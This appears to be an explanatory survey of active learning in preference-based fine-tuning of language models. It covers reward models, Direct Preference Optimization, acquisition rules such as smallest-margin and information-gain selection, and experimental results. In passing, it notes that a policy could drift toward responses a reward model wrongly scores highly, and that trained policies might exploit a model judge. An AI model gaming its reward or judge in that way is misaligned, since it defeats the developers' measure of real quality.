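# Choosing which comparisons to label in preference-based fine-tuning, and when to label them

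## How preference-based fine-tuning works and where labels are chosen

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a large language model using judgements that one response is better than another. The model first learns to predict the next word over a very large body of text. It can then write fluently and has absorbed a good deal of knowledge, but it may continue a question in the style of a web page instead of answering it, so developers train it further. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists three methods for this later training: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers; preference fine-tuning; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

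Preference-based fine-tuning trains a model on comparisons, each made up of a prompt and two responses. An oracle, either a human annotator or another language model acting as judge, labels one response as better. Prompts and responses are usually much easier to obtain than careful judgements, so a developer tends to have far more unlabelled comparisons than the label budget will cover. Developers ordinarily pick which ones to label at random. The alternative is active learning, in which an acquisition rule scores the unlabelled comparisons and sends the highest-scoring ones to the oracle. Researchers disagree about whether active learning is worth the effort, and its supporters disagree about which comparisons the rule should favour.

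### From comparisons to a reward model

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, set the pattern for preference-based fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained it in three steps with a team of about 40 contractors. In the first, supervised step, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts to train GPT-3 to reproduce answers that contractors had written. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons. OpenAI used the comparisons from all the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model, or policy, to write responses that score well, using 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. The contractors agreed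 with one another about 73% of the time, so another contractor would have labeled roughly one comparison in four differently.

Why ask for comparisons at all, when contractors can write good answers? Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, point out that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Qualities such as tone or harmlessness also have no single correct response to imitate. (Written answers and comparisons do compete for the same money.)

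To turn choices into scores, nearly everyone uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of an oracle preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding ten to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. The formula allows for an oracle that sometimes picks the worse response, most often when the two are close. The basic form also assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality, which real annotators do not.

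Reward-model training looks for scores that make the observed labels probable. Write y⁺ for the response the oracle preferred and y⁻ for the other. The loss on one comparison is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

If the model already scores y⁺ three points above y⁻, the loss is about 0.05, and training on the label barely changes the model. If the model instead scores y⁺ three points below y⁻, the loss is about 3.05, and training strongly pushes the score of y⁺ up relative to that of y⁻.

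Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that maximises

average reward − β × (divergence from the reference policy)

The reference policy is normally the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved from the reference policy's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Without this penalty, the policy can drift towards odd responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly because its training data contained nothing like them.

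### Direct Preference Optimization

The reinforcement-learning step is awkward to run because the usual algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, keeps additional large models in memory and is sensitive to its settings. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that needs neither reinforcement learning nor a separate reward model.

The derivation is short. The policy that maximises the objective above has a known form: take the reference policy's probability for each response, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

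r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Here π is the optimal policy, π₀ the reference policy and Z(x) the rescaling constant. Estimating Z(x) is expensive, because it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What is left, β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), is the implicit reward. A response has a high implicit reward if the policy has become more likely to write it than the reference policy was. Putting implicit rewards into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

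−log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The update is weighted by the probability that the current policy's implicit rewards assign to the wrong outcome. If the policy ranks the pair correctly by a margin of 3 (the difference between the two implicit rewards), the weight is 0.05. A tie gives 0.5, and ranking the pair incorrectly by 3 gives 0.95. A label's effect therefore depends on the predicted margin and on whether the oracle agrees with the predicted order, which is unknown until the pair is labeled. Much of the disagreement over acquisition rules stems from this.

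DPO is now a standard stage of post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, places it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down that model's DPO data. About 125,000 pairs use the rule of thumb that a larger model's response is better than a smaller one's. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected responses from those generated by a pool of 23 open models. A further 10,000 pairs cover multi-turn conversations.

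### One round of acquisition

Ordinary DPO starts from a finished set of labels. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, wrapped a loop around it, and most later work uses some version of that loop. One of their two tasks was summarising Reddit posts, and a round went like this:

1. Draw 2,048 prompts at random from the pool.
2. Have the current policy write two responses to each.
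3. Score all 2,048 comparisons with the acquisition rule.
4. Send the 128 highest-scoring comparisons to the oracle, in this case GPT-4.
5. Fine-tune with DPO on every label gathered so far, starting again from the original weights.
6. Go back to the first step, unless the label budget has run out.

A budget of 512 labels is enough for four such rounds. The system generates and scores sixteen comparisons for each one the oracle labels, so selection reduces the number of labels needed but requires more computation. Restarting from the original weights each round also wastes computation, but Muldrew and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of selection and assumed that labels cost more than training.

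Before any training, the policy is identical to its reference, so every implicit reward is exactly zero and comparisons can't be ranked by margin. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) avoided this cold-start problem in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* by first running DPO on existing labels.

Other systems put a separate reward model inside the loop. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collect responses, predict a reward for each, choose one pair per prompt, have a judge label it, and retrain the reward model before the next batch. They then fine-tune a language model on the finished dataset to measure the effect. Their reward model is an ensemble of many small networks on top of one shared, frozen language model. The average of the networks' outputs is the predicted reward, and the disagreement among them shows how uncertain that prediction is. Similarly,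 the uncertainty about the margin between two responses is the spread of that margin across the networks. A single DPO policy gives only one estimate of each margin, so it can't support selection rules that need the spread.

### What there is to choose

"Choosing what to label" covers four separate decisions, and experiments often change more than one of them at a time.

A system can choose prompts. One rule that Muldrew and colleagues tried ranks prompts by entropy, meaning how unpredictable the policy's responses are, and drops those with predictable responses.

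A selection method can choose which two responses to a given prompt to compare. Eight responses make 28 possible pairs, and sixteen make 120. Yang and colleagues distinguish this choice from the choice of prompts. Their instance-level selection picks one pair for every prompt, whereas their corpus-level selection ranks comparisons across the whole pool, so some prompts have no pair selected.

Responses can be on-policy, meaning the current version of the policy generates them, or they can come from elsewhere. Melikidze and colleagues use 30 open-weight models from 12 families. A pool like that will contain many pairs in which one response is much better than the other, while sixteen responses from one policy to the same prompt tend to be similar. The kinds of pairs available to a given selection rule therefore depend on where the responses come from.

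The last decision is when to label. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes three options. The offline version collects all its labels on responses from the initial policy, then trains. The periodic version stops after every 400 batches of 64 labels, trains a new reward model and policy, and uses that policy to generate the next responses. The online version updates both models after every batch of 64. Companies have used something like the periodic version. Yang and colleagues note that human labels for Meta's LLaMA-2 and Anthropic's Claude arrived in weekly batches. When to label is hard to separate from whose responses to label, because responses labelled later usually come from a better-trained policy.

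Liu and colleagues would also choose the annotator, because some people are more reliable than others on a given kind of prompt. Few experiments on language models have done this.

### The random baseline and the oracle

An acquisition rule has to beat random selection in a fair test, where both arms have the same label budget, pool and training. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) designed their experiment this way in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. The policy writes several responses per prompt, and the random arm draws pairs uniformly from the same candidates that the active arm ranks.

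Papers differ in what they mean by a "random" baseline. In *CoAct* (2026), it is a random draw of prompts from the unlabelled pool. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) use a baseline they call passive exploration and describe as standard practice: the language model writes two different responses and the oracle compares them. When one policy writes all the responses, this is much the same as writing a hundred and picking two at random, without writing the other 98. Melikidze and colleagues draw a random pair from the output of their 30 models, which will often match a strong model's response with a weak model's. A selection rule that beats one of these baselines may not beat the others.

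In most of these experiments the oracle is a model. Testing several rules on several datasets, with repeats, takes more labels than a research group can buy from people, and old labels can't be reused because the responses change from round to round. Muldrew and colleagues chose GPT-4 after giving it the same 50 comparisons twice. It gave the same answer more than 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for the cheaper GPT-3.5. Yang and colleagues treat the output of a fixed reward model as the truth, partly because groups of annotators may differ from batch to batch. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a judge rates each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the response with the higher average is labeled as preferred.

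The two Google DeepMind studies instead simulate a human labeler. A large reward model, fitted to human preference data, scores both responses, and the simulator draws the label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. The simulator's mistakes therefore follow exactly the formula that the model being trained assumes, while human mistakes need not.

A model usually judges the results as well. The common measure is the win rate, which is how often the judge prefers the trained model's responses to those of a fixed baseline.

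### Four comparisons, four rules

A small example shows how much acquisition rules can differ. Suppose the pool holds four comparisons. For each, the current model predicts a margin in favour of the first response, and an ensemble gives a spread. The plausible range for the margin extends one spread below and above the prediction, and σ converts each end of the range into a probability that the oracle will prefer the first response. Comparison B has a predicted margin of 0.4 and a spread of 2.0, so its range runs from −1.6 to 2.4, which gives probabilities of 0.17 and 0.92.

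| Comparison | Predicted margin | Spread | Range of margin | Range of probability | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.48 to 0.57 | Smallest margin |
| B | 0.4 | 2.0 | −1.6 to 2.4 | 0.17 to 0.92 | Greatest uncertainty about the probability |
| C | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 0.94 to 0.96 | Largest margin |
| D | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 to 4.5 | 0.62 to 0.99 | Largest optimistic gap |

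The smallest-margin rule, which Yang and colleagues favour, picks A. The predicted preference there is close to 50/50, and the predictions from across the ensemble are all near that value.

B also has a small margin, but in its case this is because the networks in the ensemble disagree. Asghari and colleagues select the pair whose choice probability varies most across their ensemble, and Melikidze and colleagues test a similar rule, InfoMax, which selects the pair with the widest range of probabilities. Both rules select B. D has the same spread in its margin, but its probability range is only half as wide (0.37 against 0.75) because σ flattens as margins grow.

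Asghari and colleagues give real pairs that help distinguish A from B. The prompt is to classify a remark about water-rich foods as positive or negative. The responses "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." mean the same thing, so a model can be quite certain that neither is better, as in A. The responses "positive" and "Neutral." differ in meaning, and a model that has not yet learned which one the oracle prefers is in the position of B.

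The largest-margin rule of Muldrew and colleagues picks C, because it is meant to find cases in which the policy is confidently wrong. The names and descriptions of these rules can be misleading. Oh and colleagues describe the rule they test as uncertainty-based, but after filtering prompts by entropy it takes the pairs with the largest margins, so it would also pick C from these four. *CoAct* credits Muldrew and colleagues with the reverse of what they proposed, a rule that takes the pairs of lowest certainty and would pick A.

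DeltaUCB, one of two new rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, selects D. It uses only the upper end of each pair's probability range and selects the pair with the highest, which is the pair that might turn out to have the widest gap in quality. D's range reaches 0.99 and C's reaches 0.96, even though C has the larger predicted margin.

These picks can change, because every round of labels changes the margins and the spreads. If new labels shrank the spread of D from 2.0 to 0.3 and left its margin unchanged, the top of its range would fall to 0.94, and DeltaUCB would pick C instead.

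## The case for labelling comparisons that look like near-ties

Under the smallest-margin rule, the oracle labels the comparisons for which the current model's predicted win probability is closest to 50%. In the example above, that is comparison A, where the model gives the first response a 52% chance of winning. Researchers call this uncertainty sampling, and they were already using it to train text classifiers in the mid-1990s, long before preference-based fine-tuning.

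### What a label can reveal

If the model gives the first response a probability p of winning, the label's Fisher information, a measure of how much it reveals about the underlying rewards, is proportional to p(1 − p). That product is 0.25 for an even prediction, 0.20 for a predicted margin of 1 and 0.045 for a margin of 3. Stanford's online textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* teaches readers to pick the item with the highest p(1 − p) and presents this as the principle behind every active-learning method in the chapter.

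The same quantity appears in DPO, which weights each update by the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome. The oracle agrees with the model with probability p, giving a weight of 1 − p, and disagrees with probability 1 − p, giving a weight of p. The expected weight is therefore 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for a tie and 0.09 for a margin of 3, so a near-tie has more than five times the expected weight.

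This calculation assumes that the model is wrong about as often as its margins imply. Yang and colleagues defend the assumption with a 2022 finding from Anthropic that the accuracy of its preference models, which ranged from a hundred million to ten billion parameters, roughly followed the logistic curve. A policy that has barely begun training may be confidently wrong much more often, and Yang and colleagues suggest that Muldrew and colleagues preferred large margins because their policy was at this early stage.

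Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, make a similar argument from the gradient of the DPO loss. Their formula for the size of an update multiplies a weight by how much the margin moves when the model's parameters move, but they analyse only the weight. If two responses match word for word, their margin is always zero, so the second factor is zero and labelling the pair produces no update, however large the weight.

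### Responses the policy has not learned to separate

Yang and colleagues have another argument, specific to DPO. They rearrange the implicit-reward margin as a difference between two log ratios:

margin = β [ log( π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x) ) − log( π₀(y₁|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ) ]

If the reference policy is four times as likely to write y₁ as y₂, and the trained policy is too, the margin is zero. If training has instead raised the ratio from 4 to 80, the margin is β log 20, or 0.3 at the β of 0.1 that Yang and colleagues use. A margin of zero therefore means that training has left the relative probability of the two responses unchanged, not that the policy is equally likely to write them.

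Yang and colleagues infer that pairs resembling the earlier training data should have clear margins, since DPO has already pushed those responses apart, and that a small margin means the policy has not effectively learned the pair. They admit they have no formal theory for this. They measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between policy and reference on the subsets they selected and found a rough trend in the expected direction. The divergence was far higher, at 16.18, on the pairs selected for large margins both within prompts and across the corpus.

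### One round and three rounds

To test the rule, Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B with supervised fine-tuning and an initial pass of DPO on 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They sampled eight responses from the resulting policy for each of 20,000 further prompts, which gave 28 possible pairs per prompt. To select within a prompt, they took the pair with the smallest margin, the pair with the largest, or, as the random baseline, the first two responses. To select across the corpus, they formed one random pair per prompt and kept the pairs with the smallest or largest margins.

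PairRM, an existing reward model, was the oracle. It also judged the trained policies' answers against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. GPT-4 judged the same answers separately, in case the policies had merely learned to exploit PairRM.

Yang and colleagues found that choosing the pairs with the smallest margins worked better than choosing at random, which worked better than choosing the pairs with the largest margins. This held both within prompts and across the corpus. In the corpus-level experiments, adding the 5,000 largest-margin pairs to the 15,000 smallest-margin pairs lowered the win rate, while adding the 5,000 smallest-margin pairs to the 15,000 largest-margin pairs raised it significantly. Both additions produced the same set of 20,000 pairs, so labelling only the 15,000 closest pairs worked better than labelling all of them, which in turn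 worked better than labelling only the 15,000 clearest.

Dividing each implicit reward by the length of the response, to keep long responses from dominating the ranking, did not help. Within prompts, policies trained on the smallest length-adjusted margins won 47.8% of the time against policies trained on the smallest unadjusted margins.

The table gives the share of pairs in each subset on which the policy's predicted order matched PairRM's label, as an indication of how uncertain the policy was about the pairs it selected.

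| Selection | Smallest margins | Largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Within each prompt | 55.04% | 63.10% |
| Across the corpus | 54.06% | 60.72% |

The ordering fits the classical argument, but the gap is small. If p is 55% for the close pairs and 63% for the clear ones, p(1 − p) is 0.247 and 0.233 respectively, a difference of about 6%. This estimate is crude because each subset mixes easy and hard pairs, but it casts doubt on whether Fisher information alone explains why one subset helped and the other did harm. Yang and colleagues describe their uncertainty assumption as only partly supported, and suspect that the policy overfitted to pairs it was already confident about.

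The longer experiment split 30,000 prompts into three rounds of 10,000, with 5,000 labels in each. One policy trained on the closest of the 28 pairs for each prompt, after a second cut that kept only the closest half of those pairs. The other trained on the first two responses to a random half of the prompts. Random selection brought moderate gains for the first round or two, after which the win rate fell. With smallest-margin selection it rose in every round, and it finished above a policy trained in a single round on all 30,000 prompts. Yang and colleagues credit corpus-level selection for that last result, though the three-round policy also had fresh responses to learn from each time. (They found a slight benefit, too, in labelling more in the early rounds.)

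### Labelling only below a threshold

ADPO, the method in Ji, He and Gu's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024), processes comparisons in batches and asks the oracle for a label only when the predicted margin is less than 1.5 in either direction. For the other comparisons, it trains on the model's own predictions as though they were labels.

Ji and colleagues ran ADPO on about 62,000 comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter model. ADPO used 32,000 labels and averaged 59.0 on six benchmarks, against 58.7 for ordinary DPO with every label. The gain comes entirely from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On the other five benchmarks, ADPO averaged 61.7 and DPO 62.0. Matching DPO with about half the labels would still be useful, but choosing near-ties does not seem to explain that result. When Ji and colleagues discarded the high-margin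 comparisons instead of letting the model label them, the average fell to between 58.4 and 58.5, even with 38,000 to 43,000 labels. Ordinary DPO reached 58.6 after 35,700 labels with no selection. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they are not evidence that training on near-ties alone works better than taking comparisons in dataset order.

Qi and colleagues' results look more favourable. They used an existing DPO model to score four preference datasets, then trained new models on the tenth of each dataset with the smallest score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. On all four, the resulting policies beat those trained on a random tenth by 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points of length-adjusted win rate. Reward models gained 1.3 to 4.0 points of accuracy.

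But this method filters pairs that have already been labelled. The gap is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, so nobody can compute it until the oracle has labelled the pair. The gap is also signed, so a pair that the scoring model ranks wrongly by 3 has a gap of −3 and is selected before a tie. If the scoring model misranks more than a tenth of a dataset, the selected tenth consists entirely of its mistakes and leaves out the closest pairs. The experiment would then be evidence for finding a model's confident errors, which was the aim of Muldrew and colleagues' largest-margin rule.

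### A theory of which near-ties to label

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give the case for labelling near-ties a firmer mathematical basis and change the rule for choosing comparisons. They consider a fixed pool of comparisons and a reward model that is linear in known features. Each comparison has a true margin m(z), where z is the difference between the features of its two responses. They aim to get the sign of m(z) right for every comparison in the pool, with probability at least 1 − δ, using as few labels as possible.

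At any point, the labels so far give a confidence interval for each margin. Older methods of experimental design use only the widths of these intervals. G-optimal design, for instance, minimises the largest uncertainty in the pool. Zhao and Jun point out that an interval can be wide and still lie entirely above zero, in which case the preferred response is already clear. Another label is worth more when the interval is narrow but straddles zero, because it is still unclear which response is preferred.

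Their design objective sets the share λ of labels that each comparison should receive. It picks the shares that minimise

max over z of √( zᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ z ) / |m(z)|, where H(λ) = Σ λ_z p_z(1 − p_z) z zᵀ

The numerator measures the uncertainty about a margin under those shares. H(λ) adds up the Fisher information from all the labels, so labels on one comparison can help settle another with similar features. Unlike G-optimal design, this criterion divides by |m(z)|, so a margin of 0.1 needs an estimate ten times as precise as a margin of 1. Since uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, the smaller margin needs about a hundred times as many labels.

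The square of this objective's minimum value, which Zhao and Jun call ρ*, measures how hard a particular pool is. This makes their bound on the number of labels instance-dependent. It is low for a pool of clear-cut comparisons and high for a pool full of close ones. Earlier guarantees were worst-case and gave the same rate for easy and hard pools. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound that applies to every method with the same reliability. The main term of their upper bound matches it up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on how large the true margins can be.

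The true margins are unknown, so the full algorithm estimates them in rounds and drops comparisons from its target list once their order is clear. It needs many labels. The proof requires the comparisons from the main rounds to be labelled a second time at the end, because the confidence intervals hold only if the choice of comparisons did not depend on earlier answers.

A simpler greedy rule avoids this. It scores each comparison by the half-width of its confidence interval minus the size of its predicted margin, and selects the one with the highest score for labelling. If we treat the spreads in the earlier four-comparison example as half-widths, the scores are 0.1 for A, 1.6 for B, −2.7 for C and −0.5 for D. The rule picks B rather than A, the closest pair, because the model's estimate of A's margin is already quite precise.

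Zhao and Jun work out how many labels this can save in a simple case with d unrelated comparisons, where one has a small true margin ε and the rest have a margin of 1. A rule based on width alone keeps labelling all of them until the hardest is settled, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. The greedy rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and an ε of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the width rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200.

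In practice the advantage is smaller. Zhao and Jun trained a linear reward model on top of a frozen Gemma 2 model, using Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset and adding labels 50 at a time. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule gave higher accuracy on held-out pairs than random selection, pure smallest-margin selection and three other methods. Pure smallest-margin selection started slowly but nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun then used the trained reward models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models, used as judges, favoured the greedy rule's choices over those of all five alternatives, although some of the confidence intervals included zero.

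In a synthetic test of the full algorithm, smallest-margin selection alone settled far fewer comparisons than any other method, including random selection. The pool held 60 comparisons with large margins and 40 with tiny ones, and those 40 had nearly identical features. Smallest-margin selection used its labels on the 40, which gave little information about the other 60.

### When the two responses really are equal

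If two responses are equally good, the oracle's label is a coin flip. It carries a full bit of information because it is unpredictable, but none of that information is about quality. The classical formula doesn't distinguish this case from one in which the model is uncertain only because it lacks data. For this reason, Shen, Sun and Ton prefer pairs with moderate differences in reward in *Active Reward Modeling*, and Melikidze and colleagues argue that models can learn more from clearly contrasting answers than from very similar ones.

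Zhao and Jun assume there are no exact ties, but near-ties remain, and they take many labels to resolve. If a comparison has a true margin of 0.1, the better response wins 52.5% of the time, and annotators would have to label it about 1,600 times before the expected majority stood two standard errors clear of an even split. At a margin of 1, about 15 labels would be enough. Zhao and Jun think the effort is worthwhile because a reward model should rank all responses correctly, not just identify the best one. But their goal counts misranking two nearly equal responses as heavily as misranking a good one and a terrible one, even though the first mistake does a policy very little harm. They leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

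The usual reply is that the policy may predict a tie only because it hasn't yet learned the difference between the two responses. Yang and colleagues' second argument depends on such pairs being common, and rules based on disagreement within an ensemble are meant to find them directly. Yang and colleagues' experiments can't show how common they are among human judgements, because PairRM is a fixed model that applies one standard to every close pair, without the disagreements of a team of annotators. The main evaluation then rewards the policy for learning that same standard. Yang and colleagues also treat every label as equally expensive, though they acknowledge that some pairs are harder for annotators to judge.

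## The case for labelling what the reward model is least sure of

In the earlier example, comparisons A and B both look like near-ties, but the networks in the ensemble disagree only on B. Rules based on spread are meant to send B to the oracle and leave A unlabelled.

### Doubt that labels remove and noise that they do not

Statisticians call the doubt in B epistemic uncertainty. It comes from having too little data to pin down the model's parameters, so more labels shrink it. The noise in A is aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from whatever produces the labels, such as annotators choosing arbitrarily between equally good responses, and it remains however many labels the developer buys. (A judge with a consistent bias causes a different problem, since more of its labels only make the model surer of the biased answer, and needs a design of its own.)

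Bayesian methods separate the two by keeping a probability distribution over the model's parameters instead of a single best setting. An ensemble is a rough version of this, in which each network stands for one plausible setting. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, start from a score known as BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement), which rests on a measure that the statistician Dennis Lindley published in 1956:

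information gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

Here p is one network's probability that the first response wins, and H is entropy, which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 when the outcome is certain. The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the noise that would remain if we knew which network was right. The table applies the formula to the four comparisons, using an ensemble of two networks, one at each end of the range.

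| Comparison | The two probabilities | Total uncertainty (bits) | Noise (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 and 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.17 and 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.94 and 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.62 and 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

A and B have almost the same total uncertainty, but a label on B is worth about 60 times as much as one on A, calculated from the unrounded values.

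Melo and colleagues tested whether this distinction matters with real annotators by running their selection method on human comparisons of summaries, once with total uncertainty and once with information gain. The information-gain version predicted held-out labels much better, on both Reddit posts and news articles. Total uncertainty about a two-way choice is highest when the model gives each option a 50% chance, so the total-uncertainty version amounted to smallest-margin selection with an added term for diversity. The result is evidence against labelling near-ties without considering why the model rates them as close. Melo and colleagues attribute it to noisy labels, since annotators of such datasets typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time.

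What counts as noise also depends on the reward model's inputs. Dwaracherla and colleagues believe that most of the variation in preference labels comes from differences between raters, because a single rater is unlikely to give different answers to the same question. A reward model has to treat those differences as noise if it has no information about who gave each label, but it could learn some of them if it had information about the raters.

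### Origins in games and simulated robots

Selection by disagreement is older than preference-based fine-tuning of language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari game players from human choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They used an ensemble of three reward models, each fitted to its own random resample of the labels. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they would show to a person, had each model predict which clip the person would prefer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They also gradually slowed the rate of labelling.

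Christiano and colleagues then replaced this rule with random selection and changed nothing else. They averaged five runs of 700 labels each on the robotics tasks and three runs of 5,500 labels each on the Atari games. On some tasks, selecting by disagreement performed worse than selecting at random. Annotator noise can't explain this, because the labels in these runs came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Three networks may be too few to estimate a variance well. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would improve the result.

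### Estimating the spread

Training several complete language models would take too much compute, so Melo and colleagues, like Melikidze and colleagues, share one frozen model across the ensemble. They run every prompt and response through it once, store the resulting features, and train the ensemble's small networks on those. Each network has a few million parameters. An experiment takes about a day on a single GPU, although computing the features with their largest models, which have 70 and 140 billion parameters, took about four days.

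An epistemic neural network generalises the ensemble. It takes an extra random input, the epistemic index, and each value of the index gives a different plausible reward function. The spread of a margin is how much it varies as the index changes. Dwaracherla and colleagues use the simplest version, in which the index is a number from 1 to 10 that picks one of ten small networks. Each network starts from different random weights, and training penalises it for moving away from them. This keeps the networks' predictions from all converging where there is little data. More elaborate designs can give better uncertainty estimates for the same computation.

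A model's accuracy on single labels doesn't show whether the spread between its networks is a useful measure of uncertainty. Suppose the oracle labels comparison B twice, and a model's two networks put the chance that a label favours the first response at 0.17 and 0.92. If each network is equally likely to be right, the chance that both labels favour the first response is the average of 0.17² and 0.92², or about 0.43. A single network that predicts 0.54 treats the labels as independent and gives 0.54², or 0.29. Both models give the same probability for each label alone, but their probabilities for the pair differ because, in the first model, one label is evidence about which network is right and therefore about the next label. After 40,000 labels, the epistemic network of Dwaracherla and colleagues predicted single labels about as well as an ordinary reward model did, but predicted several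 labels jointly far better.

Dropout takes even less compute. In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) add a layer to the policy that switches off a random subset of units, run the same text through it several times, and measure how much the log-probabilities vary. This needs only one model and no separate reward model.

### Optimal design for a linear reward

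If the reward is linear in known features, the spread can be calculated with a formula, without an ensemble. The reward is ηᵀφ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of features, such as the final hidden state of a language model, and η is a list of unknown weights. If z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂), the margin is ηᵀz, and the first response wins with probability p = σ(ηᵀz).

Let ℓ be 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses. The gradient of the label's log-probability with respect to the weights is (ℓ − p)z. Since ℓ has variance p(1 − p), the expected product of this gradient with its own transpose, which is the Fisher information from one label, is p(1 − p)zzᵀ. Information from separate labels adds up:

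H = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ

This is the matrix in Zhao and Jun's objective, with actual labels in place of shares. With many labels, H⁻¹ approximates the covariance of the estimated weights, so a comparison's margin has variance zᵀH⁻¹z. The spread is the square root of this variance.

Experimenters in other fields have long used such matrices to plan which measurements to take. A D-optimal design picks the labels that make the determinant of H as large as possible, which shrinks the volume of the region of plausible weights. Liu and colleagues give the logarithm of this determinant as a criterion for choosing comparisons. One more label changes the determinant as follows:

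det( H + p(1 − p) z zᵀ ) = det(H) × ( 1 + p(1 − p) · zᵀH⁻¹z )

The best next comparison is therefore the one with the largest product of p(1 − p) and the squared spread. The first factor is largest for near-ties, which is the classical argument for labelling them, and the second measures how little the existing labels reveal about the comparison. In the four-comparison example, the products are 0.96 for B, 0.28 for D, 0.01 for A and 0.004 for C, which is the same order as in the table of information gains.

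The true p is unknown, so in practice the system uses its current estimate. Liu and colleagues caution that with a deep network, the whole calculation is a local approximation, and researchers have not fully studied how good it is.

### A lopsided pool

A small example shows where the gain comes from. Suppose the reward has two unknown weights, and the developer can afford to label 20 comparisons from a pool of 100. Ninety of the comparisons inform only the first weight, with z = (1, 0), and ten inform only the second, with z = (0, 1). All are close, so p(1 − p) is 1/4. Each label adds 1/4 to one diagonal entry of H, so a weight informed by n labels has a variance of 4/n.

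| Split of the 20 labels | Variance of first weight | Variance of second weight | Determinant of H | Average variance over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 and 2 (random, on average) | 0.22 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 0.40 |
| 10 and 10 (D-optimal) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 6.25 | 0.40 |
| 15 and 5 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 4.69 | 0.32 |

Random selection uses 18 labels on the first weight, where the last few add little, and leaves the second with a variance of 2. The even split reduces that variance to 0.4. About one random draw in ten contains no comparison of the second kind, which leaves the second weight completely unknown.

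The last column averages the variance of the margin over all 100 comparisons. By that measure the random and D-optimal splits are equal, because the D-optimal split, which is even, is less precise on the common kind of comparison. The split with the lowest average variance is 15 and 5, which improves on random selection by only a fifth. So the fivefold gain matters to a developer who cares about rare prompts far more than their frequency would suggest, but one who wants good average performance on prompts like those in the pool has much less to gain.

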